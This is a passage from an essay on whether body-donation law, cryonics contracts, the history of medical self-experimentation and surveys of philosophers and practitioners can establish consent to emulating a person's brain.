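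Misjudging a donor's wishes would also have different consequences in the case of emulation. If the Beersheba judge misread Haim's wishes, Haim will never know, and the child may still have a happy life. But a good emulation would remember what the donor had wanted. If the idea had horrified him, the emulation might wake up horrified, and a court would then have evidence of his wishes that it should have had before anyone ran the scan.

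### Donating a body

American law on body donation accepts much broader consent. Most states follow a version of the Uniform Anatomical Gift Act, a model law first drafted in 1968 and last revised in 2006. An adult can give her body, or parts of it, for transplantation, therapy, research or education by signing a donor card, a will or a form for her driving licence. Under the 2006 version, her relatives cannot overrule her gift, and they cannot donate her body if she signed a refusal. If she did neither, the right to decide passes first to any agent she appointed to make her medical decisions, then to her spouse, adult children, parents and more distant relations.

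The model law does not require anyone to tell donors about a particular study. "Research" might mean work on dementia or a test of car seats, and "education" might mean a weekend course for surgeons. England is stricter about who may consent. Donors must consent to anatomical examination themselves, in writing and before a witness, and their families cannot consent for them after they die.

The American model law also forbids selling body parts for transplantation or therapy, but not for research or education. This allows companies that critics call body brokers to offer families free collection and cremation, then supply the bodies or parts to researchers for a fee.

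#### Doris Stauffer

Doris Stauffer, who had Alzheimer's disease, died in Arizona in 2013. Her son Jim hoped scientists could study her brain and gave her body to a broker called the Biological Resource Center. He signed a form permitting medical research and ticked a box to refuse military, traffic-safety and other non-medical experiments. About ten days later, he received a box of ashes.

Reuters found out in 2016 that the company had cremated one of her hands and sent the ashes to her son. It had sold the rest of her body for an Army project, which used it in an experiment on the damage done by roadside bombs. Nobody used her brain for Alzheimer's research. The project used at least 20 other bodies in blast tests without permission from the donors or their relatives. Army officials said they had never received the consent forms and had relied on the company's assurances.

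The company's owner, Stephen Gore, pleaded guilty in 2015 to running an illegal enterprise and received probation. In November 2019, a civil jury awarded $58 million to ten of the 21 people who had sued over the company's treatment of donated bodies. The company had closed years earlier, so the verdict did not guarantee payment.

Jim Stauffer's consent was more specific than the law required, and he had expressly refused this kind of use. His refusal had no effect because the broker kept the form when the body went to the Army. A laboratory that receives a brain scan should therefore have to read the donor's original consent itself rather than rely on the seller's word. Even that would not have protected Doris Stauffer if her son had agreed to this use, because she had not made the choice herself and the law gave him the authority to make it.

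#### The Harvard morgue

A more recent scandal took place at Harvard Medical School, which donors had good reason to trust. Cedric Lodge managed the morgue at the school, which received bodies for teaching and research. From 2018, he stole heads, brains, skin and other parts from bodies the school had finished with, took some of them home, and sold them to buyers in other states. He pleaded guilty in 2025 to transporting stolen human remains, and a federal judge sentenced him that December to eight years in prison.

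Some families also sued Harvard. Anatomical-gift laws generally protect people who handle donations in good faith, and a lower court had dismissed the claims. In October 2025, the court that decided *Woodward* revived them, finding that the families had alleged enough to suggest Harvard had not acted in good faith. It did not decide whether the allegations were true. An emulation law could go further and deny protection to any holder who failed to check who had access to a scan.

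The donors in this case chose a sensible institution, but they could not choose who would later work in its morgue. Someone who leaves her scan to a respected university would have the same problem, perhaps in a worse form. An employee could copy the scan and leave the original in place, which would be harder to notice than a head missing from a body.

#### Why the body is a poor model

The explosion violated what Doris Stauffer's son had agreed to, and quite possibly what she would have wanted, and he had to live with knowing about it. Philosophers disagree about whether such treatment can wrong the dead, but she could not feel the explosion. Many people are comfortable donating their bodies for research they know almost nothing about, probably because they will not be there to experience any misuse.

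Unlike a corpse, an emulation might feel pain. A contractor studying how people react to explosions could put one through a simulated blast, restore it from the scan and repeat the test the next morning. The contractor could call this research, the same word that appears in a general gift for "research or education" that the donor might have signed. That gift was adequate for a corpse because the worst it could do was go against her wishes, damage her reputation or hurt her family's feelings. It would be a mistake to read her signature as permission to expose a sentient being to pain. The mistake would be easy to make because cryonics organisations commonly use anatomical gifts to take custody of their members' bodies.

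## Cryonics and brain preservation contracts as consent to emulation

If a company ever asks to emulate a cryonics patient, its best evidence of his consent will probably be the papers he signed when he joined. Harms (2026), in *Nectome*, counts about 250 people stored at each of the two largest organisations, Alcor in Arizona and the Cryonics Institute in Michigan. EBSCO puts Alcor's figure at more than 260 by 2026. Harms is an AI researcher who visited the Oregon brain preservation company Nectome in March 2026 and bought two preservations from it, so he is well informed about the field but not neutral.

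### A gift and a service contract

An Alcor member signs two main documents. In the *Last Will and Testament for Human Remains and Authorization of Anatomical Donation*, he donates his remains for cryonics research and gives Alcor complete custody of them. In the *Cryopreservation Membership Agreement*, Alcor promises its best efforts to preserve and store him in return for money, typically a life insurance payout. He needs both because a service contract may not be enough to stop his relatives from burying him, and the donation does not oblige Alcor to keep him preserved.

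The German company Tomorrow Biostasis combines the two in a similar way. In its sample *Support and research agreement*, the customer donates his body and pays a monthly fee. An attached will gives the company *Totenfürsorge*, the right under German law to look after a corpse and arrange its funeral. Nectome's clients would also donate their brains and bodies for research, its chief scientist, Borys Wróbel, said in a press report reposted in *Huge leap for brain preservation* (Prisco, 2026).

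Relatives can still cause trouble, so the organisations try to prevent it. The Cryonics Institute has a Next of Kin Agreement in which relatives promise not to interfere. It also advises members, in the sign-up guide *#6: Optional additional steps*, to consider legally removing hostile relatives from control of their remains.

These documents give an organisation control of a body without making it a guardian. A guardian must put her ward's interests first, and a court can replace her if she does not. A cryonics patient is legally dead, so he cannot be a ward. Under Alcor's *General Terms and Conditions for Cryopreservation Membership*, he is a donor and Alcor is a charity. Alcor owes him no fiduciary duty (a legal duty to act in his interests) and does not hold his money in trust. The gift makes Alcor his "next-of-kin", but only for matters such as obtaining his medical records and cremating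 whatever it does not preserve. A separate form, the *Cryonics Medical Power of Attorney*, covers his treatment while he is alive and unable to decide for himself. Such powers normally end at death, so nobody has a duty to protect him when someone proposes to emulate him.

The emulation would have little protection either. Alcor's terms give rights only to the member, Alcor and those to whom the contract properly passes, so the emulation gets none if it is a new person. If it is the member, it is bound by his agreement not to hold Alcor liable for decisions made in good faith and to cap any damages at the amount he paid. A court might well refuse to enforce those clauses against someone who was suffering, but a company that had made a defective emulation would have a motive to argue that the emulation was the same person as the donor.

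### What the forms provide for revival

Under Alcor's agreement, once Alcor judges in good faith that it can "satisfactorily" revive and rehabilitate a member at a practical cost, it must use its best efforts to do so. The agreement does not define revival or mention emulation. In Alcor's *Cryopreservation Membership Agreement Addendum*, the member chooses whether to preserve his whole body or only his head, and what Alcor may publish about him, but not when, how or whether anyone revives him. He can also ask Alcor to store samples of his other organs if none of his brain survives, though a member who chooses that option can't be hoping for emulation.

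Other organisations describe their aims in language that fits bodily repair better than emulation. A member who signs the American Cryonics Society's *Consent for Cryopreservation* hopes to have his "life, identity, and health" restored. Tomorrow Biostasis aims for the "resuscitation/reconstruction of the body and personality". Reconstructing a personality could mean emulating it, but the stated aim also includes the body.

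Nectome is much more explicit. Its founder, Aurelia Song, writes in *Less Dead* (2026) that the company is officially neutral between uploading, biological revival and any other method. It plans to ask each client whether to restrict "destructive uploading".

| | Alcor | Tomorrow Biostasis | Nectome, according to Song and Harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is emulation named as a form of revival? | No | No | Yes, as one possible method |
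| Can the client refuse it? | The form offers no such choice | The sample contract offers no such choice | Yes, in an interview before death |
| Can the client require it? | No | No, and there is no right to any revival | The client can ask for it, but nobody promises revival |
| Who decides on revival? | Alcor | Not specified | Apparently a separate non-profit, guided by the interviews |
| What if the organisation fails? | Alcor tries to transfer the remains or preserve them chemically | The company can change the storage provider, but no clause covers its own insolvency | The non-profit keeps the body, and the client says beforehand whether to cremate it if custody is at risk |

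The Nectome column is less certain than the others because it describes plans. As of April 2026, the company had not yet preserved a client, and the arrangements for the non-profit were unsettled.

The problem in the last row has already occurred. The Cryonics Society of California, which preserved the first person, James Bedford, in 1967, relied on relatives to keep paying for refrigeration. According to Asterisk's *Brain Freeze*, also by Song, many families stopped after a year or two. The society folded and all its clients thawed except Bedford, who is still in storage. Alcor now collects the money at or before death, but its terms still let it end a member's preservation regardless of the member's stated preferences.

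### Chemical fixation

Nectome's method, aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, first links the brain's proteins with a fixative and then adds antifreeze compounds. In 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation, which Hayworth co-founded, awarded a prize for a pig brain preserved this way because the connections between its neurons remained traceable. Sparks Brain Preservation, a separate organisation in Salem, Oregon, formerly called Oregon Brain Preservation, also uses fixatives.

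Fixation suits scanning because neuroscientists normally fix brain tissue before imaging it with an electron microscope. To revive a fixed brain biologically, someone would have to undo the chemical links throughout it without losing the structure they hold together. McKenzie and colleagues call this a major challenge, and they say the same about repairing the damage from pure cryopreservation. However, researchers have restored some electrical function to slices of mouse brain cryopreserved without fixation, and nobody has done anything similar with fixed tissue.

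A client who chooses fixation and forbids emulation may therefore be choosing never to be revived. She could still hope for very advanced technology that repairs tissue molecule by molecule, but a company ought to tell her plainly how much her chance of revival depends on her answer. Harms regards uploading as the obvious use of Nectome's service for people like himself and Song. Song also helped to found Eon Systems, the company behind the fruit fly "upload", and still advises it. Clients should know this when Song tells them Nectome is neutral.

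Even so, choosing fixation is not consenting to emulation. Someone might choose it because it preserves fine structure better, or because her family could then hold an open-casket funeral, which Nectome advertises as an advantage. She might expect that people will eventually be able to repair her. Her choice is useful evidence of what she wanted, especially if she understood the difference, but it would be safer to ask her.

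Some Alcor members could end up chemically preserved without having chosen it. If Alcor cannot afford to continue cold storage and cannot find another organisation to take a patient, it may preserve him "by chemical or other suitable means". It must first give 90 days' notice to his named contacts or to others with an interest in his preservation. This is kinder than letting him thaw, but it would put a patient who had hoped for a repaired body into a condition better suited to scanning, and his papers would still not record whether he consents to emulation.

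### Nectome in 2018 and 2026

Nectome was much less neutral about revival when it first became known. In March 2018 its website read, "What if we told you we could back up your mind?" Fortune (2018) put the price at $10,000. MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is 100 percent fatal* reported that the company hoped to begin preserving terminally ill customers while they were alive under anaesthesia, which would kill them. It had already preserved the brain of an elderly woman in Portland, starting two and a half hours after her death. A company that arranges body donations had supplied her body. A general donation to science might well cover that experiment, but it would not show that she wanted anyone to read her memories.

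A few weeks after this damaging publicity, the MIT Media Lab ended a research subcontract with Nectome, which had by then collected more than $200,000 in deposits, according to Korosec (2018), in *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup*. The following January, the company told Begley (2019), in *After ghoulish allegations, a brain-preservation company seeks redemption*, that these customers were just 30 "early supporters" of its research and that it had not promised or offered them anything. Someone who paid after reading about backing up her mind could easily have expected more, even if that may be a fair description of the customers' legal position. A valid consent process would have cleared this up before the company took her money.

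Nectome's 2026 preservation service begins only after legal death. A terminally ill client would travel to Oregon and use the state's assisted-dying law, with a team waiting next door because the company has found that preservation must start within about twelve minutes of death. The full price is $250,000, although early buyers could pay as little as $20,000. Buyers can transfer a preservation to somebody else, so the buyer may not be the person preserved. Nectome says it would then ask the person to be preserved about her own wishes.

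Its questions about revival are better than those in the older forms. A client might accept destructive uploading only after a wait of 100 years, or only after 1,000 other people had tried it and liked it. The second condition is a clever way to handle unknown risks, because it makes her consent depend on evidence that does not exist yet. It would work best if somebody also counted the emulations that disliked the result or could not report how they felt.

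### Three disputed or difficult cases

In *Re JS* (2016), a 14-year-old girl in England who was dying of cancer asked the High Court to help her be cryonically preserved, so that doctors might one day cure her and wake her up, even if it took hundreds of years. Her mother supported her, but her father at first objected. He worried that she might wake in 200 years with no relatives, perhaps unable to remember things, alone in America at 14. She was too young to make a valid will, so Mr Justice Peter Jackson gave her mother the sole right to decide what happened to her body. He stressed that he was settling a dispute between her parents, not endorsing cryonics. She died that October, and her body went to the Cryonics Institute.

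The girl had asked for a cure, and an emulation would not be one. The court respected her wish to be stored, but it did not have to consider what anyone might later do with her brain. Her father had asked what her life would be like if the plan worked, and that question would be central to any decision to emulate her. Alcor's agreement has a line for a parent to sign if the member is a minor, and an emulation of such a member might reasonably want to revisit what the parent accepted.

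*Pilgeram v. Alcor* concerned whether Alcor had followed a member's choice about how much of his body to preserve. Laurence Pilgeram, a scientist, died in California in 2015. Alcor preserved his head and sent the ashes of the rest of his body to his son Kurt, who sued, saying that his father had arranged to have his whole body preserved. Alcor maintained that it had acted within the contract. Its present terms let it override a member's choice between head and body in certain circumstances, including a shortage of money. If Alcor added a "no emulation" box to the same form, a member who ticked it would have good reason to ask whether Alcor could override that choice too.

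Kim Suozzi, an American with brain cancer, raised money online for her preservation and moved to Arizona near the end of her life to be close to Alcor. She died in January 2013, aged 23, and Alcor preserved her head. She clearly wanted this. But scans later suggested that the antifreeze compounds had reached only the outer part of her brain, leaving the rest exposed to ice damage. She could not have known this when she signed, and it greatly affects what an emulation of her might be like. Even a donor who had explicitly asked for emulation might not have wanted one made from a brain in that condition.

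### Whether the forms meet the conditions for consent

Alcor's forms are fairly good as consent to storage. The member accepts that preservation causes damage now considered irreversible, and that nobody knows the probability of success. Two witnesses independent of his family and of Alcor affirm that he is of sound mind and under no undue influence. He can cancel by registered letter while he is alive. Alcor's *Cryonics 1st Quarter 2022* (2022) said that the organisation wanted more members only if they were well informed and gave "true consent".

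The forms fail as consent to emulation mainly because they do not disclose the risks of being revived. Nearly all of their many pages of warnings concern reasons the member might never be revived. They do not warn him that he might wake in pain, that strangers might control his mind, or that somebody might run a thousand copies of him. A member who thinks he has nothing to lose except money needs to know about these outcomes. At least one company has noticed the problem. Harms reports that Nectome intends to ask clients whether it should cremate them if the world seems to be heading towards a fate worse than death.

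The forms also handle withdrawal of consent poorly. Only the member can cancel his agreement, and he cannot appoint an agent to do it, so if he develops dementia he may lose that power years before he dies. Alcor, however, can amend its terms on 30 days' written notice, and the clause makes no exception for members who are already in storage. In theory, it could add a definition of revival that included emulation. A court would probably not accept that a dead man had agreed to a change because he was sent a notice. But Alcor can also assign its contracts to another organisation, which might be less scrupulous and try to make this change, in a clear case of consent laundering.

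### If emulation is banned when revival becomes possible

A private contract cannot authorise a crime, so a ban without exceptions would prevent Alcor from emulating its members whatever they had signed. In Alcor's agreement, the member already acknowledges that future laws may determine whether anyone can revive him. Under the *Emergency Standby Provisions*, Alcor is not responsible for legal problems that make revival "illegal or impractical". Alcor would presumably keep storing him in the hope that the law changed or that doctors learned to repair his body. The wait would do him little harm as long as the money for storage lasted.

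These documents might still help an organisation get around the ban. Tomorrow Biostasis can change the storage provider at any time, after which the new provider's conditions apply, and its customers' wills permit it to send their bodies abroad. Diane Blood had to go to court before she could take her husband's sperm to Belgium, but Tomorrow Biostasis would already have the customer's written permission. Nectome plans to ask clients which countries, if any, their remains should never enter, and other organisations could easily ask the same.

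Suppose the ban has a consent exception, and a company applies to emulate a man who joined Alcor in 1995 and never wrote anything about uploading. The company has a reasonable case. He signed up for a technology that did not exist, so he must have expected other people to choose the method. Cryonicists had been discussing uploading for years, and he could have objected to it in writing. He also left it to Alcor to judge when he could be revived. If emulation is the only method that ever works, a strict reading of his papers would leave him dead because nobody had thought to give him a consent form for it.

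However, he let Alcor judge whether revival was possible, not whether emulation counts as revival. People who work in the field disagree about that, and if an emulation is a new person, making one does not revive him. "Rehabilitate" also suggests medical treatment. In 2022, Alcor published a detailed plan for reviving its patients, a book by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas about repairing them with microscopic robots. A member who read it would have expected to wake up in a body. Alcor wrote the forms, so a court would have some reason to interpret any ambiguity against it, as courts often do with standard contracts.

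The better reading, in line with *Woodward*, is that silence permits only storage. The company could still succeed if it found other evidence, such as a letter in which the man asked for emulation and showed that he understood the risks. Alcor already lets living members replace their addendum at any time, so it could learn their wishes by adding a page about emulation and asking everyone to fill it in.

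Even scanning patients who are already in storage would be a serious step, because it would end any chance of the bodily revival they probably had in mind. It might be justified if their organisation was collapsing and they would otherwise thaw, just as Alcor keeps chemical preservation as a last resort. Whoever scanned them would still not have permission to run the scan.

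## Case histories of researchers who experimented on themselves

A healthy researcher who wants to be emulated can say now exactly what she agrees to, so she does not have to rely on the wording of an old storage contract. She can also appeal to a long tradition of doctors and scientists whom many people admire for trying dangerous procedures on themselves. The Nuremberg Code seems to make an exception for such researchers.

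### The exception in the Nuremberg Code

Point 5 of the Nuremberg Code forbids experiments when there is reason to believe beforehand that they will kill or disable the subject, "except, perhaps, in those experiments where the experimental physicians also serve as subjects".

According to Shuster's *Fifty Years Later* (1997), Leo Alexander and Andrew Ivy, two American doctors who helped the prosecution, supplied much of the Code's wording. Each included an exception in his suggested wording for point 5, with earlier American yellow fever experiments in mind.

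Annas (2010), in *Self experimentation and the Nuremberg Code*, traces the self-experimentation exception in point 5 of the Code to a problem for the prosecution. In 1900 and 1901, American army doctors under Walter Reed had exposed volunteers to yellow fever, knowing that some might die, and the Nazi defendants could have said that they had done the same. But members of Reed's team had also served as subjects, including Jesse Lazear, who died, though Reed himself had not. An exception for doctors who shared the danger would therefore distinguish his work from theirs. Alexander wanted point 5 to mention Reed's experiments by name, and Ivy's wording excepted experiments like those on yellow fever, in which the researchers served as subjects alongside other people. Reed's work hardly mattered at the trial, because Ivy testified that he could not remember the details.

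Annas thinks the judges should have left the exception out. In his view, a researcher's willingness to take part in a life-threatening experiment "adds nothing" to the question of whether it is justified.

The word "also" makes the clause an awkward precedent for emulation, because it describes doctors who share a danger with other people and whose courage might excuse what happens to those people. A researcher who survives her scan does not share the emulation's danger, so the clause does not fit her if the emulation is somebody else. It better fits a living researcher who asks for a destructive scan, since she would be the subject of an experiment certain to kill her. However, her colleagues would have to kill her, and the clause does not specify whether one volunteer among the experimenters is enough.

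Later codes did not keep the exception. Morris, Jussim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Science Is the Thing* that the Belmont Report of 1979, which sets out the principles behind American research rules, has no provision for self-experiment. *Severe experimental folate deficiency in a human subject* (2014), which reports a self-experiment, says in its ethics statement that the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki did not mention the practice either.

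### What review boards require

In 1983, Henry Wagner of Johns Hopkins University let a colleague inject him with a radioactive tracer for a brain scan. The team had just used the same tracer and scanner on a baboon. The scans were the first of working dopamine receptors in a living primate. Morris and colleagues note that the published paper mentions no review board or consent form.

Wagner could not do this so casually today. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *111.9 Organization Policy on Investigators as Study Participants* (2025) says self-experimentation is "generally discouraged" and needs specific approval from the review board. An older Johns Hopkins guideline, *Investigators as Study Participants (Self-Experimentation)* (2005), gives two reasons for requiring review. Researchers excited by a possible discovery may overlook the danger to themselves, and critics of medical research would exploit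 an accident.

The federal regulations known as the Common Rule do not distinguish a scientist who studies herself from a volunteer she recruits, but they apply only to research that a participating federal agency conducts or supports, as HHS's *Background of Human Subjects Research* explains. A privately funded self-experimenter may therefore need a review board's approval only because her employer requires it, and a private emulation company might not require it.

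Employers differ on whether researchers may experiment on themselves. Pennington Biomedical Research Center's *Investigators as Study Participants (Self-Experimentation)* (2021) bans researchers from enrolling in their own studies, partly because they would have a conflict of interest in reporting anything that went wrong. The University of Houston's *Self-Experimentation* allows it after review, but a researcher who is the only subject must sign a statement that she is acting voluntarily. In a survey published in 2019, about a third of the ethics committees that replied had a policy on self-experimentation, and about a third did not require review. Committees with a policy were no more likely than the others to require review.

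Decisions about self-experiments can seem arbitrary. Sara Riggare, a Swedish engineer with Parkinson's disease, studied her own symptoms by tapping on a smartphone for a few days and using a nicotine e-cigarette. According to *Patient, study thyself*, her doctoral committee would not let her defend her thesis because she had no ethical approval for the experiment. Evan Morris, a brain-imaging researcher, asked his review board in 2006 to let him be a subject in his own study of alcohol and dopamine. The board's questions included "How will the investigator consent himself?"

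Morris and his colleagues think the board confused procedure with principle, since what matters is that the subject is informed and agrees. They are right about Morris, who would receive the alcohol himself. But a board would have good reason to ask the same question of a researcher who planned to emulate herself, because she could study emulation thoroughly and still not know whether the one who woke up would be her.

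### Four researchers

In 1929, the German doctor Werner Forssmann wanted a safer way to get drugs into a failing heart than injecting them directly. He practised on a corpse and knew that physiologists had already used a catheter to measure pressure inside the heart. His superior told him not to try it on himself, but Forssmann pushed a catheter through a vein in his arm to his heart, then climbed the stairs to the X-ray room to get a picture of it. The catheter could have disturbed his heart's rhythm and killed him, but he reported no pain and no later ill effects. *First-in-human to proof-of-concept* recounts that his employer dismissed him. He shared a Nobel Prize in 1956.

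In the early 1980s, Barry Marshall, an Australian doctor, suspected that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, causes stomach ulcers, contrary to what most specialists believed. After failing to infect piglets, he drank a culture of it in 1984. He soon developed stomach inflammation, nausea and vomiting, and treated himself with antibiotics. His experiment showed that the infection could make a healthy person ill, though it did not prove that the bacterium causes ulcers. Marshall shared a Nobel Prize in 2005, and treatments based on his work have probably saved millions of lives.

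The case closest to emulation is Phil Kennedy's. He is an American neurologist whose electrodes had let paralysed people move a computer cursor with brain signals, and he needed recordings of the brain activity behind speech to turn it into words. According to Digital Trends' *Healthy neurologist pays for brain electrode implant in controversial self experiment*, he became his own subject because he was frustrated by the obstacles to this work. One obstacle was that the US Food and Drug Administration had withdrawn its approval for the electrodes until he supplied more safety data. In 2014 he went to Belize where, according to Matador Network, he paid the country's only neurosurgeon to place electrodes several millimetres deep in his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement.

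Kennedy was healthy before the operation. His brain swelled afterward, and he woke unable to speak or move, according to Proto (2017). The loss was temporary. element14's *Doctor sacrifices himself in order to understand the human brain* describes a 12-hour first operation, a ten-hour second one to implant the electronics, and about four weeks of recordings. That is little data for two long brain operations, though he could hardly have collected it any other way.

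Matador Network adds that Kennedy is attracted by the idea of leaving the body behind and keeping only the brain, so he might have been a willing donor. But his electrodes recorded from his brain without creating a second mind. A researcher who let surgeons record from her brain to help them build an emulation would be taking a risk much like his. Her consent would do much to justify that risk, but whoever later ran the emulation would need a further justification.

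The most recent of the four, Beata Halassy, is a virologist whose breast cancer had come back after a mastectomy and chemotherapy. By 2020, a new tumour had grown into her chest muscle. According to *Self-censorship* (Pugh, Wilkinson and Savulescu, 2025), she told her oncologist that she would inject the tumour with viruses from her own laboratory, first a measles vaccine strain and then a virus that causes flu-like symptoms at worst. Her doctors agreed to monitor her and to step in with ordinary treatment if necessary. Within two months the tumour had shrunk and come away from the muscle, and surgeons removed it. She had been in remission for 45 months when her case report came out in 2024.

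Halassy's review board said that her report did not need ethical review because it was a case of self-experimentation, but she still had trouble finding a journal because of ethical concerns about self-experimentation. Pugh and colleagues defend its publication. They ask how large the known risk was, whether she could have reduced it, whether doing more research first would have deprived her of the chance to benefit, and whether the likely benefits justified the risk. She does well on most of these questions, though she used research-grade viruses when clinical-grade ones might have been safer. Waiting for more research could have let her cancer spread.

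A self-emulator would do much worse on the same questions. Nobody can estimate the risk, and a healthy researcher loses little by waiting until someone can. Even a dying researcher could have her brain scanned after death and leave instructions not to run the scan until the evidence improved, because stored data, unlike a tumour, do not get worse with time.

### What lists of self-experiments leave out

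Weisse (2012), in *Self-Experimentation and Its Role in Medical Research*, counted 465 instances of self-experimentation over two centuries. The practice peaked in the early 20th century and has declined since. Eight of the experimenters (1.7%) died, none of them after 1928. The result supported the experimenter's hypothesis in 89% of the cases, according to Discover's *These five doctors experimented on themselves and made big breakthroughs*.

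Medical hypotheses are not normally right nine times in ten. More likely, people remember and write about the successes, so such lists make self-experiment look more productive than it is. If Marshall had drunk his culture and felt fine, or had been sick for an unrelated reason, few people would have heard of it.

The bias in the death rate is harder to judge. Some fatal self-experiments may have been mistaken for illness or suicide, but known deaths are also more memorable than harmless experiments. The 2019 survey also covered members of scientific academies in the United States, Britain and Europe. Half of those who replied had experimented on themselves, and about a fifth had done something they could call serious. Scientists who had experimented on themselves may have been more likely to reply, but the practice must still be far more common than 465 cases in 200 years would suggest,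 so the real death rate is probably lower than 1.7%. Respondents mostly thought self-experiments valuable, though they rated surgical implants like Kennedy's more negatively than positively.

A list of self-emulations could be more misleading than any of these, because failures could be easier to hide. Lazear's colleagues could not hide his death, but a laboratory could delete nine emulations that woke in distress and publish a paper about only the tenth.

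### Whose risk it is

People usually excuse self-experimenters because the risk is their own, but this has not always been enough. *No Right to Trifle with Human Life*, a short 1886 note, calls a man who infects himself with an unknown disease "a fool, albeit a noble one", and says that we may not gamble with our own lives any more than with a neighbour's. Most ethicists are now more permissive. *Ethical considerations for researchers developing and testing minimal-risk devices* states the modern view that independent review can seem unnecessary when researcher and subject are the same, because autonomous people may choose to impose risks on themselves.

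Annas goes further and says that an experiment on oneself alone is self-indulgence, not research. Pugh and colleagues would generally leave private self-experiments alone, as long as the experimenter has no help and uses no institution's resources. They are stricter when other people might be hurt. Halassy's viruses, for example, were live and could in principle have infected people near her.

A self-emulator could not meet these conditions. She would need a large team and an enormous budget. More importantly, if the emulation is another person, the experiment has a second subject, who bears the worst of the risk.

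The four researchers also had some power to act on what they felt. Forssmann could pull the catheter out, and Marshall could take antibiotics. Kennedy briefly lost even the ability to ask for help, but he had chosen the operation himself. An emulation in a panic would have to persuade the surviving researcher to stop, and she would not feel its panic whatever she decided.

If the donor is scanned after dying of something else, no original survives alongside the emulation. On the view that she survives as the emulation, she is taking the risk herself, and her case resembles Halassy's apart from the possibility of waiting. If she does not survive as the emulation, her case does not resemble a self-experiment.

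### How well the researcher understands it

Marshall knew more about what the bacterium would do to him than the specialists who doubted him. Pugh and colleagues use him to show that a scientist can understand a risky experiment well enough to choose it freely. They also doubt that desperation or the hope of glory invalidates such a choice, although review boards constantly worry that it does.

An emulation researcher would understand the scanner, the model and the gaps in both, but she would not know what a faulty emulation feels, because nobody does. Before their experiments, Marshall had seen patients with the infection, and Forssmann had other people's measurements and a corpse to practise on. Her nearest equivalent would be emulated animals, which could not describe their experiences.

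The researcher's expertise makes her consent to what happens to her more likely to be valid, because she would know how little anyone knows about the experiment, whereas a dying patient might mistake it for a treatment. But her expertise does not entitle her to decide what may be done to someone else, just as a virologist's knowledge of viruses would not entitle her to inject a colleague.

### Going first as a sign of good faith

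Researchers who go first also show that they believe in what they are doing. A volunteer may reasonably trust a drug more if its inventor has taken it. But the inventor's sincerity does not make him right or give him permission to use other people. In the 1980s, the French immunologist Daniel Zagury injected himself with an experimental AIDS vaccine because he did not think he could give it to anyone else first. The Daily Herald reports that soon afterwards he gave it to a small group of children in what was then Zaire. His willingness to inject himself did not justify involving them. Three adults who later received the product died. The authorities eventually dropped an investigation of Zagury, but the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) restricted collaborations with him.

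Researchers who experiment on themselves can also put pressure on junior staff to follow. When an employee wants to join a study run by her supervisor, NIH (2020) requires researchers to tell her that refusing will not affect her job, and requires someone else to watch her give consent. An emulation laboratory whose director had already been scanned would need safeguards at least as strong.

If the director survived her scan unharmed, it is not obvious that she was the first to take the risk. If she thought beforehand that she might wake up as the emulation, agreeing to the scan took courage and is fair evidence that she expected the emulation to be all right. But if she orders the laboratory to run the stored scan a year later, she is no braver than any other experimenter.

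The researcher could keep her own stake in the outcome by committing, before the scan, to having the emulation run at once. But then she could not call it off if an emulated monkey showed signs of agony the week after. The gesture means the most when she gives up the power to protect the emulation, so it is a bad thing for a regulator to reward. She would show good faith better by letting the emulation end the project, knowing that this might ruin her.

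## Surveys on uploading, identity and bans

A researcher who arranges her own emulation bears the risk herself only if she survives as the emulation. Several surveys cover whether a person would survive in this way, and others cover whether emulation would work or whether the law should allow it. The answers show how much disagreement a donor ought to hear about before she consents, though they cannot show who is right.

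### Whether the donor would survive

In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers asked English-speaking philosophers around the world 100 questions. One was whether a person survives or dies when their brain is replaced by a digital emulation. Another was whether a traveller survives or dies when a teletransporter rebuilds them from new matter.

In 2025, *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* asked a similar question of people who work on preserving the dead for possible revival. Respondents imagined the best possible emulation of themselves and said whether they expected it to be a revival in which their experience continued. Those who would never want to be preserved could answer as they thought a particular cryonics customer would.

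| Who answered | What they judged | Survival or revival | Death or no revival | Other or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,016 philosophers | Digital emulation | 27% | 54% | 19% |
| 1,575 philosophers | Teletransporter | 35% | 40% | 26% |
| 22 biostasis practitioners | Ideal emulation | 73% | 23% | 5% |

The philosophers' figures, from PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, include people who only leaned towards an answer. The most popular view of personal identity was the psychological one, favoured by 44%. Only 27% thought that a person survives uploading, so many philosophers seem to accept the psychological view without believing that an uploaded person survives.

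Some of the philosophers may doubt that a computer could be conscious. In the survey, 39% accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems would be conscious, and 27% rejected or leaned against it. That doubt might also explain why they were more pessimistic about emulation than about the teletransporter, which produces a living brain.

It also makes the "death" answers, given by 54% of respondents, hard to interpret. Some may have meant that nobody would wake up and others that a new person would, and the survey did not separate the two. The donor is dead in both cases, but only in the second would there be someone who could suffer.

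A regulator can't use 27% as its credence that the emulation is the donor, because a share of votes is not a probability. Philosophers who answered "death" because they think emulations feel nothing also did not say what they would believe about one that could suffer. The right figure could be well above 27%, but it can't be calculated from the survey.

The practitioners were much more optimistic, but only 22 of the 46 people invited took part. The organisers found them through a conference and their own professional networks, and warn that people who choose this work are likely to be hopeful about it and may have money at stake. Several of the organisers work for preservation companies. The organisers also regret offering "mostly or fully" as a single answer, since someone who mostly expects to survive may still have serious doubts.

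The practitioners who expected revival did not necessarily want it, either. The organisers point out that a person who believes the emulation would be her has more reason to worry about who controls the computer.

They also cite a 2022 survey in which about half of the cryonicists who took part felt that an emulation of them would be them in the ways that matter. A company may want to emulate a member who never mentioned uploading. If he was typical, the company has only about an even chance of being right to assume that he would have regarded emulation as revival.

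A majority on either side would not settle whether consent transfers, since most philosophers could be wrong about survival. But a donor should know about the disagreement. A company that told her only that 73% of practitioners expect emulation to be revival would be misleading her, as would a surgeon who quoted only colleagues who sell the same operation. Patients are allowed to hold minority views, so she may still agree with the practitioners, as long as she knows she is in the minority.

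### Whether a preserved brain holds enough

Even a donor who is sure about survival needs to know whether her brain could yield a working emulation. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 had published on the physical basis of memory, and the other 279 had presented work at a conference on computational and systems neuroscience.

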